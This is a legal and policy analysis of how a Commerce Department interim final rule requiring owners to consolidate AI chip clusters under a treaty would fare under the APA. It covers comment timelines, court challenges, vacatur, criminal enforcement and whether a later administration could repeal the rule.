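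### Two calendars

Both calendars below are illustrative. They assume that Congress has passed an implementing statute without special procedures, that Commerce has a draft ready on the day the treaty enters into force, that OIRA has already cleared that draft, and that there is emergency clearance for the register.

The first calendar uses a 15-day comment period.

| Day | Step | How it could slip |
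|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce publishes the proposed rule | Owners start splitting clusters |
| 15 | Comments close | Owners ask for more time |
| 30 | Commerce finishes its replies and sends the final rule to OIRA | Thousands of comments take longer to answer |
| 44 | OIRA finishes an expedited review | A full 90-day review would end on day 120 |
| 47 | Commerce publishes the rule and both chambers receive it | Paper copies arrive late |
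| 107 | The rule takes effect after the 60-day delay | A 75-day margin would push this to day 122 |
| 120 | Treaty deadline | Owners have had 13 days to comply |

This calendar fails even if every step goes as planned, because MIRI's draft requires owners to file transfer plans by day 106, one day before they have any duty to move their chips. An executive order under section 801(c) could fix this. The rule could then take effect on day 77, when the APA's 30-day wait ends, leaving owners 29 days to file. Commerce could save more time by finding good cause to waive that wait as well.

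The second calendar uses an interim final rule with the findings set out above.

| Day | Step | How it could slip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce publishes the rule and delivers it to Congress; the freeze and the duty to declare take effect; comments open | OIRA disputes the foreign affairs exclusion and has not finished its review |
| 30 | Owners file declarations | Commerce has no control number for the form, so it cannot penalize owners who ignore it |
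| 60 | Comments close | Comments reveal that a receiving facility lacks power |
| 75 | The relocation duty takes effect | Congress receives the rule more than 15 days late |
| 106 | Last day to file transfer plans | Owners have not found space |
| 120 | Chips are in place and the United States submits its register | The technical body has not approved every transfer |

Under this schedule, the relocation duty would take effect 15 days after the Congressional Review Act's delay ends, so no presidential order would be needed. The freeze would keep clusters intact in the meantime. Owners would know their obligations from day 0 and could begin planning, and they would still have 31 days to file after the duty took effect.

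A lawsuit could disrupt the second calendar more than any clearance could. If it followed the timetable of the truck-license case, a court would suspend the chip rule on day 45, and Commerce could not enforce it again until day 168, seven weeks after the treaty deadline.

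## What happens if the rule is challenged in court

The D.C. Circuit suspended the interim truck-license rule 45 days after publication. In March 2026, a federal judge in Washington struck down the main parts of an interim final rule on immigration appeals even sooner, 30 days after publication and 10 days after opponents sued. Chip owners could bring a similar challenge if the consolidation rule were issued under an ordinary implementing statute, but mostly could not if Congress copied ECRA's bar on APA review.

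### Who can sue and when

A challenger can sue over the lost chance to comment only if the rule also threatens a concrete interest of theirs, such as possession of an AI chip cluster. The challenger then has to show only "some possibility" that the agency would reconsider its decision.

People other than chip owners can also meet that test. In *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), five nonprofits that represent immigrants challenged a rule in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The government argued that the nonprofits had chosen to incur any extra costs, and that the rule would save them work by ending most appeals quickly. Judge Randolph Moss compared this to telling Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses, that a limit on new homes would help it by saving on lumber and nails. He held that the nonprofits could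 sue because the rule would interfere with their core work. A startup that rented time on a university's cluster could make a similar argument if relocation would interrupt its service. An advocacy group that had only spent money opposing the treaty probably could not sue.

An owner could sue as soon as Commerce published the rule, without waiting for a fine. Challengers generally have six years to sue the United States. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this period starts when a rule injures the challenger, not when the agency issues it. Corner Post, a truck stop that opened in 2018, could therefore challenge a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit-card fees. By the same reasoning, a company that bought its first covered cluster eight years after consolidation could challenge the rule then.

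Congress can set a shorter time limit for suing. In *JEM Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the D.C. Circuit stated that where a statute allows 60 days to sue, the court will not hear later claims that an agency skipped public comment, even from someone defending against enforcement. A 60-day limit in the chip statute would remove much of the long-term risk, but it would also push every owner with doubts about the rule to sue while Commerce was trying to meet the treaty deadline.

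### How *Amica* reached judgment in ten days

The Board of Immigration Appeals reviews immigration judges' decisions. Its backlog grew from 37,285 cases in 2015 to 202,946 in 2025. The Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), an interim final rule published on February 6, made dismissal the default. The board, which was receiving about 400 appeals a day, would hear an appeal only if a majority of its permanent members voted to do so within 10 days of filing. Most people would have 10 days to appeal instead of 30, and would lose any argument they left out of the first form.

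On February 26 the agency extended the comment period but refused to change the March 9 effective date. The nonprofits sued within hours and asked for a stay, an order postponing the rule. Moss was able to rule outright on the lack of prior comment because the dispute was a narrow legal one and the agency had already given its defense in the rule. He heard argument on March 6 and ruled on March 8.

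The agency had claimed the foreign affairs exemption, arguing that faster deportations would discourage illegal migration and build momentum with other governments. Moss rejected this under the clearly-and-directly test because the rule governed proceedings in the United States, under American law, about people already there, and carried out no international agreement. Moss thought the agency's reasoning could exempt nearly any immigration rule and many aviation and environmental rules. The agency also failed the undesirable-consequences test, partly because it was inviting public comments "at this very moment".

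A chip rule that carried out a treaty would have a much better claim to the foreign affairs exemption, but Moss's last point could still weaken that claim. If Commerce issued an interim rule and invited comments, it could hardly argue that public discussion would itself damage foreign relations. It would have to argue that delaying the rule to wait for comments would cause the damage.

A judge might decide a foreign affairs claim over chips as quickly as Moss did, because it would depend mostly on the texts of the treaty and the rule. A good-cause claim, which the immigration agency had not made, could take longer, because the parties would probably dispute how fast owners can divide a cluster and whether any had started doing so. The judge would need the agency's evidence on both questions.

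### Why some of the rule survived

Moss did not strike down the whole rule. The agency had also relied on the APA's exemption for procedural rules. In the D.C. Circuit, that exemption covers internal housekeeping but not a rule that substantially alters people's rights or interests, even if it looks procedural.

The rule had a severability clause, meant to keep the valid parts in force if a court struck down others. Moss therefore considered the provisions separately where he could. But he treated the 10-day deadline, the default dismissal and the loss of unraised arguments as a unit, because together they would deny most people any real appeal, and he vacated all three.

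The provisions that survived governed cases the board had agreed to hear. They required both sides to file briefs at the same time within 20 days, restricted extensions and replies, ended immigration judges' review of transcripts, and reassigned overdue cases. Moss refused to stay these provisions because the nonprofits had not shown that the changes went beyond internal procedure, or that letting them take effect during the case would cause the nonprofits irreparable harm. He left open whether a fuller record could support a later challenge.

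Five days later the agency told immigration judges that the appeal deadline was still 30 days (*EOIR and DOJ issue final rule changing BIA administrative appellate review regulations*, Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2026). In May, *Feds To Challenge Nix Of Fast-Track Immigration Appeals Rule* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government would ask the D.C. Circuit to revive the rule. In June, Sury published *New BIA Procedural Rules* (2026), a guide for lawyers to which provisions were in effect.

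Commerce should include a severability clause and make sure each part of its rule can work without the others. A freeze on moving clusters makes sense even if a court strikes down the relocation duty. But if the rule punished a late declaration by ordering immediate relocation, a court might treat the declaration and relocation requirements as a unit and strike down both.

The immigration rule also shows the risk of a very short comment period. The agency had adopted some of the same changes in 2020, after a 30-day comment period that drew 1,284 comments. Two federal courts blocked that version before it took effect, largely because they thought 30 days was probably too short for such a broad rule. The comparison is imperfect because the pandemic had made commenting harder, but a challenger would still cite those rulings against a 15-day comment period on chips.

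### Asking for a stay

Section 705 of title 5 lets a court postpone a rule's effective date while it hears the case. The challenger must show that it will probably win and would probably suffer irreparable harm without a stay. The court also weighs the hardships on both sides and the public interest. If the challenger does not show irreparable harm, the court will deny the stay on that ground alone.

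Owners would struggle to meet this test against a freeze, because they could keep using their chips where they were. They would have a stronger case against relocation. Losses that money can repair usually do not count as irreparable, and in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) the Supreme Court said that courts generally need not block a taking when compensation is available. A reliable payment scheme would therefore help Commerce resist a stay. Owners would emphasize harms that money could not easily repair, such as exposure of trade secrets to foreign inspectors.

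The government would answer that a stay could put the United States in breach of the treaty. Courts give such arguments weight. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's sonar training because the military's need outweighed the possible harm to whales. But Commerce would need evidence of how other countries would react, and that evidence would be less persuasive if those countries were also behind schedule.

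A quick final ruling could suit both sides better than a stay. In the calendar for an interim final rule, chip relocation becomes mandatory on day 75. A court that acted as quickly as the one in *Amica* could rule on day 30, before anyone had to move chips, and Commerce would still have 90 days to correct the rule.

### Vacatur after *CASA*

When a court finds that an agency wrongly skipped comment, it usually vacates the rule. Vacatur normally benefits everyone the rule covers, so if a California company won, an Ohio university that never sued would be free of the rule too.

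In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited a similar remedy, the nationwide injunction, which bars the government from enforcing a policy against anyone. The Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the parties complete relief. In a footnote quoted by Just Security, the Court said it was not resolving whether the APA authorizes vacatur. It had also left that question open in *United States v. Texas* (2023), as the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* explains.

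Courts have continued to grant broad relief despite the limit on injunctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counted 34 cases with nationwide injunctions against the second Trump administration before the CASA ruling. A year later, 14 of those injunctions were still in force, and courts had issued injunctions in 16 more cases. In two of the original 34 cases, the court had vacated the challenged action under the APA.

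Lower courts broadly agree that the APA allows vacatur, but several justices have questioned it. Law professor Nicholas Bagley, a critic of the practice, told Bloomberg Government that the issue "seems to cry out for Supreme Court review" (*Top Court’s Injunctions Ruling Moves Focus to Administrative Law*).

Stays under section 705 are also uncertain. Moss cited the D.C. Circuit's *Make The Road New York v. Noem* (2025), a case about fast-track deportations, for the view that *CASA* does not control such stays. But in July 2026, a different D.C. Circuit panel suspended the stay in that case entirely until the court's judgment formally took effect (*Make The Road New York v. Mullin*).

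A visa case is the largest recent example of vacatur. In January 2026 the State Department stopped issuing immigrant visas to people from 75 countries, saying it wanted to keep out those who would rely on public benefits. On August 21 Judge Jeannette Vargas of the federal court in Manhattan vacated the policy and every refusal based solely on it, and sent those cases back for new decisions, according to Mehta and Chowdhary (2026).

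Immigration law gives consular officers the authority to decide whether an applicant qualifies, and Vargas held that the secretary of state could not override it with a blanket ban, according to ABC News' *Judge strikes down Trump administration policy that suspended immigrant visas* (2026). She did not rule that State should have taken comments. A chip rule that exceeded its statute would likewise be unlawful even if the agency had followed a better procedure.

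Three weeks earlier, a judge in Washington had granted much narrower relief against the same policy, ordering State to make a new decision by a set date on the application of a Brazilian investor with advanced cancer, according to EB-5 Insights. If the Supreme Court eventually rejects vacatur, such relief could become normal. Commerce could then keep enforcing a defective chip rule against owners who had not sued, at least until they sued or joined a class action.

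Vacatur also does not stop an agency from trying again. On August 26 the visa challengers asked Vargas to enforce the ruling after reports that State had paused immigrant visa appointments worldwide, citing a training program. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Amid Reports of Mass Visa ‘Pause,’ Groups File Emergency Motion* (2026) gives the challengers' account. Commerce could respond to vacatur more openly by issuing a new interim rule with better evidence. That would be realistic if the court had found the evidence of evasion too weak, but not if it had found that Congress never gave Commerce the power to move the chips.

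### Leaving a defective rule in force

A court can send a rule back to the agency without vacating it. Judges weigh how serious the agency's error was against how disruptive vacating the rule would be. The D.C. Circuit left the airport screening rule in force on this basis. The Congressional Research Service describes such outcomes as exceptions, especially when an agency took no comments at all.

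Commerce could argue that vacating the rule would let owners scatter their clusters before the department could issue a replacement. This argument would be strongest for the freeze, which costs owners little. Congress could also tell courts to leave a treaty-implementing rule in place for a fixed period while the agency corrected its procedure. This would reduce the risk of missing the deadline while still letting owners challenge the rule in court.

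The APA also tells courts to take account of "prejudicial error", so they should ignore mistakes that harmed nobody. This seldom excuses an agency for skipping public comment. The D.C. Circuit will not treat a complete failure to take comments as harmless if there is "any uncertainty at all" about its effect. There is an exception if the agency adopted the only reasonable rule. Commerce might use that exception for the basic duty to place covered clusters in declared facilities, which the treaty would dictate, but not for choices about which owners moved first.

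Courts can impose a milder remedy when an agency skips the 30-day wait. Two appeals courts treated such rules as ineffective for the missing 30 days and valid afterward. If a court did the same with a chip rule, an owner who split a cluster on day 10 could escape punishment, but the relocation duty on day 75 would still apply.

### Whether later comment cures the defect

*Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020) arose from a requirement that employers' health plans cover contraception. In 2017 the government issued two interim final rules that let employers with religious or moral objections opt out. It took comments afterward and issued nearly identical final rules. A federal appeals court ruled against the final rules because the government had not kept an open mind while considering the comments.

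The Supreme Court reversed. It found no open-mind requirement in the APA and held that the interim rules had given the public notice and a chance to comment, so the final rules were procedurally valid. The Court did not decide whether the government had good cause to issue the interim rules.

On a narrow reading, the decision protects a final rule once the agency has completed every step, but does not excuse an interim rule issued without good cause. Nielsen (2023), in *Interim Final Rules and the APA*, describes a broader reading that would let an agency issue an interim rule without good cause as long as it later takes comments and finalizes the rule. Nielsen warns that this would gut the comment requirement for most rules.

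Courts have continued to strike down interim rules that agencies had not yet replaced. A California court struck down restrictions on visas for skilled workers in December 2020, and Judge Kelly and Judge Moss struck down interim rules in *E.B.* and *Amica*, respectively. These results fit the narrow reading. Once an agency has issued a final rule, however, challengers gain much less by attacking the original procedure, as the truck-license litigation showed in 2026. Courts may also dismiss a challenge to the interim rule as moot because nothing remains to vacate.

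*Little Sisters* would therefore be more useful to Commerce for keeping chips in declared facilities than for getting them there. A final rule issued 270 days after the treaty took effect could be upheld even if the interim rule had been defective. But a court could have suspended the interim rule before day 120, and the final rule would not undo the missed deadline.

### An owner prosecuted for keeping chips

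An owner might ignore the rule and challenge it only if the government prosecutes. Section 703 of the APA allows people to contest an agency's action in a criminal case unless the law gave them an earlier, adequate and exclusive chance to do so. The best guide to such a challenge is a group of prosecutions under the Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act (SORNA) of 2006.

SORNA made it a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, for sex offenders to travel between states and fail to register. Congress let the attorney general decide whether the law covered people convicted before it passed. In February 2007, seven months after the law passed, the attorney general issued an interim rule that immediately applied it to all of them. He claimed good cause, arguing that delay would leave the law's reach uncertain and expose the public to more sexual assaults.

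Billy Joe Reynolds, who had an earlier conviction in Missouri, moved to Pennsylvania that year without updating his registration. The Supreme Court held in *Reynolds v. United States* (2012) that the law did not cover people convicted before it passed until the attorney general validly applied it to them, so his new conviction depended on the interim rule. The Third Circuit then overturned that conviction, finding no good cause because the attorney general had relied on the general dangers that led Congress to pass the law, not on a particular harm that a comment period would cause.

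Other appeals courts had reached different results.

| Court and case | Did the government have good cause? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Circuit, *Gould* (2009) | Yes | Conviction upheld |
| Sixth Circuit, *Cain* (2009) | No | Conviction overturned |
| Eleventh Circuit, *Dean* (2010) | Yes | Conviction upheld |
| Ninth Circuit, *Valverde* (2010) | No | Charges dismissed |
| Fifth Circuit, *Johnson* (2011) | No, but the error was harmless | Conviction upheld |
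| Third Circuit, *Reynolds* (2013) | No | Conviction overturned |
| Eighth Circuit, *Brewer* (2014) | No | Conviction overturned |

The Fifth Circuit considered the error harmless because the attorney general had already addressed the objections that Johnson raised in court. The Third Circuit disagreed with that approach, reasoning that people who had no chance to comment couldn't build a record, so a court could rarely know what their comments would have changed.

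The courts also disagreed about how closely to examine the claim of good cause. The Sixth Circuit appeared to decide for itself whether good cause existed, while the Fifth Circuit asked only whether the attorney general had acted reasonably. In a case about telephone fees, the D.C. Circuit decided the legal issues independently but deferred to reasonable factual findings. The Congressional Research Service thinks that *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision on deference to agencies, probably settles the matter in favor of the D.C. Circuit's approach. If so, a judge in a chip case would decide independently whether the risk of evasion can amount to good cause, but would accept Commerce's estimate of how fast owners could split a cluster if the evidence reasonably supported it.

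The SORNA precedents would still matter because prosecutions usually take place where the offense occurred. The Ohio university would be in the Sixth Circuit, which overturned a conviction. A data center in northern Virginia would be in the Fourth Circuit, which accepted good cause. One in Texas would be in the Fifth, which might call the error harmless. Prosecutors could therefore win against one owner and lose against another who had done the same thing.

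A later final rule would not necessarily save a prosecution for violating the interim rule. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2012), the Sixth Circuit upheld a conviction under the Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act because the defendant had failed to register after the attorney general issued guidelines that had gone through public comment. By that reasoning, an owner who kept a cluster on day 130 in defiance of an invalid interim rule could argue that a final rule issued on day 270 applied only to later conduct. That argument would have little force for an owner who still kept the chips after day 270.

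Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by putting the basic duty in the statute. If the law itself made it a crime to keep an undeclared cluster, prosecutors would not need to prove that Commerce had followed the right procedure. They would still depend on the rule for details, such as where an owner had to deliver the chips.

Congress could also require owners to bring any challenge early. During the Second World War, a price-control statute gave sellers 60 days to protest a regulation and let them appeal to a special court, but barred them from disputing the regulation's validity later. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), which involved a man convicted of selling beef above the legal price. Congress would have to state such a bar clearly, because the Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that defendants in civil enforcement cases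 can normally dispute an agency's reading of the law unless Congress has ruled that out.

### Defending a rule with a thin record

Even with a valid exemption, Commerce would have to show that the rule was not arbitrary. Courts ask whether an agency considered the important aspects of a problem and explained its choice. Public comments help an agency find problems before a rule is challenged. Suppose Commerce gave owners 30 days to move liquid-cooled servers, but most receiving facilities had only air cooling. A commenter would probably have mentioned this, and Commerce could have changed the deadline or defended it. If Commerce learned of the problem only from a lawsuit, its lawyers could not supply the missing explanation in court.

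Nielsen sees this kind of review as a way for courts to restrain interim rules after *Little Sisters*. Such review could be a serious obstacle for a chip rule written in a few weeks, although private meetings with data center operators would reduce the risk.

An agency that skips public comment can't be challenged for ignoring comments, the complaint that forced USTR to explain its China tariffs more fully. But an agency that responds poorly to comments may get to improve its explanation while the rule stays in force, as USTR did, whereas one that wrongly skipped comment is more likely to have its rule struck down.

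Commerce would also give up a useful defense. Courts often refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised during the comment period. In *Koretoff v. Vilsack* (2013), almond producers argued that the Agriculture Department had no power to make them treat raw almonds against salmonella. The D.C. Circuit held that they had forfeited the argument by not raising it during the rulemaking. A challenger to an interim chip rule could raise any objection for the first time in court, having had no earlier opportunity. Commerce would recover this defense only for the final rule, after the comment period on the interim rule had closed.

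### What a court could restore

Vacating a rule would not return any chips, so an owner who had already moved a cluster would need a further order. *CASA* still allows a court to give complete relief to the people who sued. The court might vacate the transfer orders and tell the government to return those owners' hardware, much as Vargas vacated individual visa refusals. But MIRI's draft requires the Coalition Technical Body to approve any transfer, and an American judge could not order an international body to approve one. The United States might then have to choose between disobeying its own court and breaking the treaty.

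Faced with that choice, a judge might leave the rule in place. In *Sugar Cane Growers v. Veneman* (2002), the Agriculture Department had paid farmers in surplus sugar to plow under part of their crop, without first taking public comments. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the department but did not vacate the program. The farmers had already destroyed the crops, so the court said "the egg has been scrambled" and saw no way to restore the earlier position. The same reasoning would help Commerce once most clusters had moved. Owners would therefore have a strong reason to seek a stay before relocation began.

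If the chips had already been destroyed, their owner could recover only money. The APA does not allow damages, so the owner would normally have to seek compensation for a taking in the Court of Federal Claims. The government's procedural mistake in issuing the rule should not defeat that claim. In *Del-Rio Drilling Programs v. United States* (1998), the Federal Circuit held that officials can take property within the meaning of the Constitution even when they act unlawfully, as long as they act within the general scope of their duties.

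Compensation normally covers the market value of the property, not lost customers or an abandoned research project. Commerce could keep more remedies available by requiring facilities to label each owner's chips and store them intact. It could also wait to destroy any chips until it had issued a final rule and the courts had decided the first challenges.

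## Comment after issue, public legitimacy and durability

A consolidation rule could survive every lawsuit and still treat some chip owners badly, because nobody outside the government read it before it took effect. An interim final rule lets the public comment afterward, but agencies do not always follow it with a final rule. GAO found that they had not done so for more than half of the major interim rules issued without a proposed rule from January 2013 to January 2025.

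### What prior comment is for

Public input gives agencies fuller information and makes their decisions more legitimate and accountable, according to ACUS's *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024). For a chip rule, the most valuable information might be about owners whom the definition of a cluster covers unintentionally. Because broken chips count until the technical body certifies their destruction, a university with 14 working H100s and three broken ones in a nearby storeroom would exceed the threshold of 16. Three departments that each kept an eight-chip server in the same machine room would also exceed it, even if nobody had ever connected the servers. A film studio with a mix of old and new graphics processors might not know whether it had a covered cluster.

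Commerce could respond to comments by arranging quick certification for broken chips, publishing a method for adding up mixed hardware, and raising the remaining problems with the technical body, but it could not rewrite the treaty's definition.

Cassidy Levy Kent's *“Foreign Affairs” Assertion May Impact Public Comment, Timing for U.S. Trade Rules* (2025) says that comments on trade rules have often led agencies to adjust standards, correct errors and clear up ambiguities. The firm gives no figures and represents companies that benefit from commenting, but the comments on the chemical weapons rule in 1999 fit its description.

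Comment also lets the people a rule will burden explain how it affects them. Suppose a hospital uses 24 H100s to analyze scans and has promised patients that their data will never leave the building. Using the same chips remotely in another company's data center would break that promise. The hospital could ask Commerce to monitor the chips on site instead, but only if Commerce asked for its views before the move.

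Finally, comment forces officials to explain themselves. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), the D.C. Circuit wrote that agencies must answer significant points raised in comments. If Commerce ordered universities to move their chips before large data centers did, a commenter would ask why the least powerful clusters had to go first. Commerce might have a good reason, such as that small owners can easily hide their chips, but it would have to publish that reason or change the schedule.

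### What happens to comments on interim rules

GAO's figures cover 116 major interim final rules from 16 agencies.

| Major interim final rules issued without a proposal, January 2013 to January 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All such rules | 116 |
| Agency asked for comments | 115 |
| Agency received comments | 109 |
| Agency later issued a final rule | 52 |
| Final rule documented how the agency considered the comments | 49 |
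| No final rule | 64 |

Agencies now request comments on a much larger share of the major rules they issue without a proposal than they did from 2003 to 2010, when the share was 63%. When they later issue a final rule, they nearly always discuss the comments.

The count of 64 unfinished rules probably overstates agencies' negligence. The Small Business Administration issued 31 of the 116 rules, and 30 of those concerned emergency loans during the COVID-19 pandemic. Finalizing a rule for a closed loan program would help nobody. Agencies issued a few other rules only weeks before GAO's period ended. But agencies also left interim rules unfinished before the pandemic. A 2020 study by the American Action Forum, a policy institute, found that agencies had never finalized about 60% of the interim rules they had published since the early 1990s.

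Comments made after a rule is issued can still change it, but GAO did not count how many of the 52 final rules differed from the interim versions, so its figures don't measure how often this happens. In November 2019, the Education Department issued an interim rule on canceling the student loans of disabled borrowers. It changed the rule in response to comments in August 2021, 21 months later. A correction that slow would be of little use to an owner who had to move a cluster by day 120.

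The figures are also little evidence of what would happen with chip rules. Only three of the 116 rules cited the military or foreign affairs exemption, and one of those concerned services for troops returning to civilian life. The only Commerce rule on the list dealt with sea scallops. BIS's Affiliates Rule is a closer comparison and a less encouraging one, because BIS has left the comments on it unanswered for more than a year.

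Nielsen gives reasons to expect less from comments made after a rule is issued. Officials who have published a binding rule tend to defend it, partly from inertia and partly because people look for evidence that they were right. Companies may also have spent money to comply, which makes changing the rule more expensive. And if the public comes to see the comment period as a formality, people with useful information may not bother to send it.

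This is a plausible account of how officials behave, but it is not a measurement. Mark Seidenfeld, a law professor who favors wider use of interim rules, doubts that comments submitted before a rule is issued achieve much either. Seidenfeld thinks agencies usually know most of what matters before they publish a proposal, and that most comments do not persuade them. Squillace (2024), in *Best Practices for Agency Use of the Good Cause Exemption for Rulemaking*, a report for ACUS, replies that this is only sometimes true. Commerce would know a lot about the largest data centers, but much less about a film studio's graphics processors.

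Taking comment only after publication would therefore do more harm for some parts of the chip rule than for others. Commerce could later correct a bad form or a confusing definition with little harm to anyone, but it could not restore the months of research a hospital lost to an unnecessary move.

### The case for acting first

Seidenfeld argues that a rule that improves on the existing situation should take effect sooner, and that the agency can improve it afterward. On this view, courts should be more lenient toward interim rules than toward rules with no comment period. A treaty strengthens the argument, because owners could scatter their chips while Commerce read comments.

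Other governments that had begun moving their own chips might see an American comment period as a chance to renegotiate the agreement. If each country waited for proof that the others were acting, a two-month American delay could stall it. Secrecy matters too, because foreign governments as well as American evaders could read a proposal that revealed inspection plans.

Defenders of a fast rule can also question how democratic the comment process is. Seidenfeld thinks it favors groups with a concentrated interest, while individuals often do not understand the issues. Cloud companies would have lawyers and engineers to write hundreds of pages about consolidation, while people who feared dangerous AI would each have little reason to comment on transfer schedules. Those people would already have had a say through Congress's public debate on the implementing statute, and perhaps through the Senate's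 vote on the treaty. A comment period could give companies that lost in Congress a second chance to delay consolidation.

That argument works best for decisions that Congress made. Senators who voted for consolidation would not have voted on whether a particular hospital had to move its servers in the first month.

### The case against routine exemptions

Critics of the exemptions accept that government sometimes has to move quickly. Bonfield (1972), in *Military and Foreign Affairs Function Rule-Making Under the APA*, wanted to balance public participation with efficient government, and objected to setting aside early public involvement "solely on the basis of minor inconvenience or expense". Freezing chip clusters without prior comment could pass that test, because missing the treaty deadline would be much worse than an inconvenience. Issuing a compensation formula without prior comment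 might not, if doing so mainly saved Commerce work.

In 2016 the American Bar Association, whose committee had written the early drafts of the foreign affairs exemption, called for narrowing it, as ACUS has also urged. Squillace's own proposals, which are not ACUS's, focus on good cause. They would require prior comment on major rules except when a statute rules it out, when an emergency threatens public health, safety or welfare, or when comment is unnecessary because the rule does not affect outsiders' rights or benefits. A chip rule could meet the emergency condition, but Commerce would have to explain in detail why waiting would cause substantial harm.

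Squillace also interviewed agency officials about how they decide that comment would be contrary to the public interest. A lawyer at BIS replied that "everything we do is in the public interest, why else would we do it?" The lawyer may have been joking about a vague phrase, but the remark shows why critics want courts to examine these claims, since officials rarely doubt that their own rules are urgent and useful.

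Public trust could help Commerce locate AI chips. Commerce could find a 100,000-chip data center without help, but it would depend on universities and small companies to report clusters it did not know about. Owners who considered the rule arbitrary might be less willing to report theirs. No study has tested this for AI chips, and some owners would hide their clusters however fair the procedure was.

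### Are agencies overusing the exemptions?

GAO found no steady rise before 2025 in the number of major rules issued without a proposal. Agencies issued 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, mostly because of the pandemic, and then returned to roughly their earlier rate of ten or fewer a year.

*Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) argues that the administration has restricted public participation in broad and novel ways. It cites a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31% of the final rules they issued from January 20 to July 31, 2025. That figure alone does not show an increase, because GAO found in an earlier report that agencies issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without a proposal from 2003 to 2010.

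The stronger evidence concerns the reasons agencies now give for skipping comment. In December 2025 the Justice Department used an exception for grants to change its civil rights regulations without comment, arguing that those regulations apply to organizations receiving federal money. In April 2025 the Energy Department repealed a rule on showerheads a week after the President ordered it to, and gave no reason beyond the order. These examples suggest that an agency can stretch an exemption with little risk when few people have a reason to challenge it. They do not measure how often agencies go too far, because Hart-Curran and Kranz chose them to illustrate a problem and nobody sued over the showerheads.

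An agency may replace an interim rule before a court rules on a challenge to it. On July 31, 2025, EPA issued an interim rule postponing deadlines for oil and gas companies to cut methane emissions. Environmental groups sued, arguing that EPA lacked good cause. EPA issued a final rule 125 days later, on December 3, and the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case against the interim rule as moot, so no court decided whether that rule was lawful. In a similar case about steel mills, the court instead combined the challenges to the interim and final rules. If a court treated a chip rule the way the D.C. Circuit treated the methane rule, Commerce could finish consolidation before anyone learned whether its exemption was valid.

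### Would the next administration keep the rule?

AI chip rules have proved easy to drop. The Trump administration abandoned the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule within months, and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule within six weeks without a change of president.

Hart-Curran and Kranz describe a quicker series of reversals over coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking. In July 2025, EPA issued an interim rule delaying emissions standards because it considered the deadlines infeasible. That autumn it rescinded the delay after deciding that companies would not face significant immediate problems. In November the President exempted every coke oven from the standards for two years, calling the timetable onerous. Hart-Curran and Kranz think an ordinary comment process might have led EPA to one reasoned decision. They may be right, but it would not have prevented the President's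 exemption, which came from a separate power in the Clean Air Act that required no comment.

These cases show that rules issued quickly can be short-lived, but not that skipping comment was the cause. In 2025, Congress used the Congressional Review Act to overturn agency actions that had gone through full public participation. A president who opposed a chip treaty could also withdraw from it or stop enforcing the rule, whichever procedure Commerce had followed.

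The choice of exemption would still affect how easily a later administration could repeal the rule. An agency normally has to take comments on a repeal, as it does on a new rule, unless an exemption applies to the repeal itself.

- **Foreign affairs.** A successor might well qualify. By DiCarlo's reasoning in *Mast*, that breaking an international commitment is itself a foreign affairs function, Commerce could end consolidation without comment even if doing so breached the treaty.
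- **Good cause.** Fear of evasion would not help, because nobody needs to hide chips from a repeal. A successor might claim that comment was unnecessary because the rule was unlawful. The White House promoted that theory in 2025, but few agencies have used it, and Hart-Curran and Kranz doubt that courts would accept it where the agency still had choices to make.
- **A special statute.** Congress could exempt the first rule and urgent treaty amendments but require prior comment on a repeal. The illustrative text for an implementing statute does the first part, and Congress could add a sentence to do the second, so that a successor could not fall back on the foreign affairs exemption.

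A full exemption modeled on section 4821 would give the rule the least protection against repeal, because a later administration could repeal it without comment and with almost no judicial review. If ordinary review remained, a court could at least require the agency to explain the repeal. In December 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts rejected a pause on wind energy approvals because agencies had relied on the President's order without explaining the decision or considering alternatives. Companies that had built declared facilities could challenge an unexplained repeal on similar grounds.

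The effect on treaty partners can only be inferred. A foreign government could read about the AI Diffusion Rule, see that courts suspend interim rules, and decide to keep some of its own chips in reserve, but none of the evidence here shows a government reasoning that way about American rulemaking. A government might care much more about what inspectors found. A rule that put the chips in monitored facilities by day 120 could reassure it more than a carefully debated rule that arrived in month eight. Consolidation would also make a reversal visible, because inspectors would notice owners taking their chips back.

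Prior comment could make an American commitment more believable if it reduced the government's chance of losing in court or gave companies a reason to support the rule, but less believable if it caused the United States to miss its first deadline.

### Safeguards that need not delay the rule

Commerce could gain some of the benefits of prior comment without delaying the freeze. The table uses the calendar for an interim final rule. Comments close on day 60, relocation becomes mandatory on day 75, owners must file transfer plans by day 106, and the treaty deadline is day 120. The 10-day decision period and the monthly reports are illustrative.

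| Safeguard | Cost in days | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Early hardship waivers | None for the rule; 10 for each applicant awaiting a decision | Too many waivers could put the United States in breach |
| Published answers to comments | None if Commerce answers the urgent ones by day 75 | Thousands of comments could overwhelm the staff |
| Reports to Congress every 30 days | None | Congress may ignore them |
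| Final rule due by day 270 | None | Courts often give a late agency more time |
| Expiry if there is no final rule | None at first | A lapse could release the chips |

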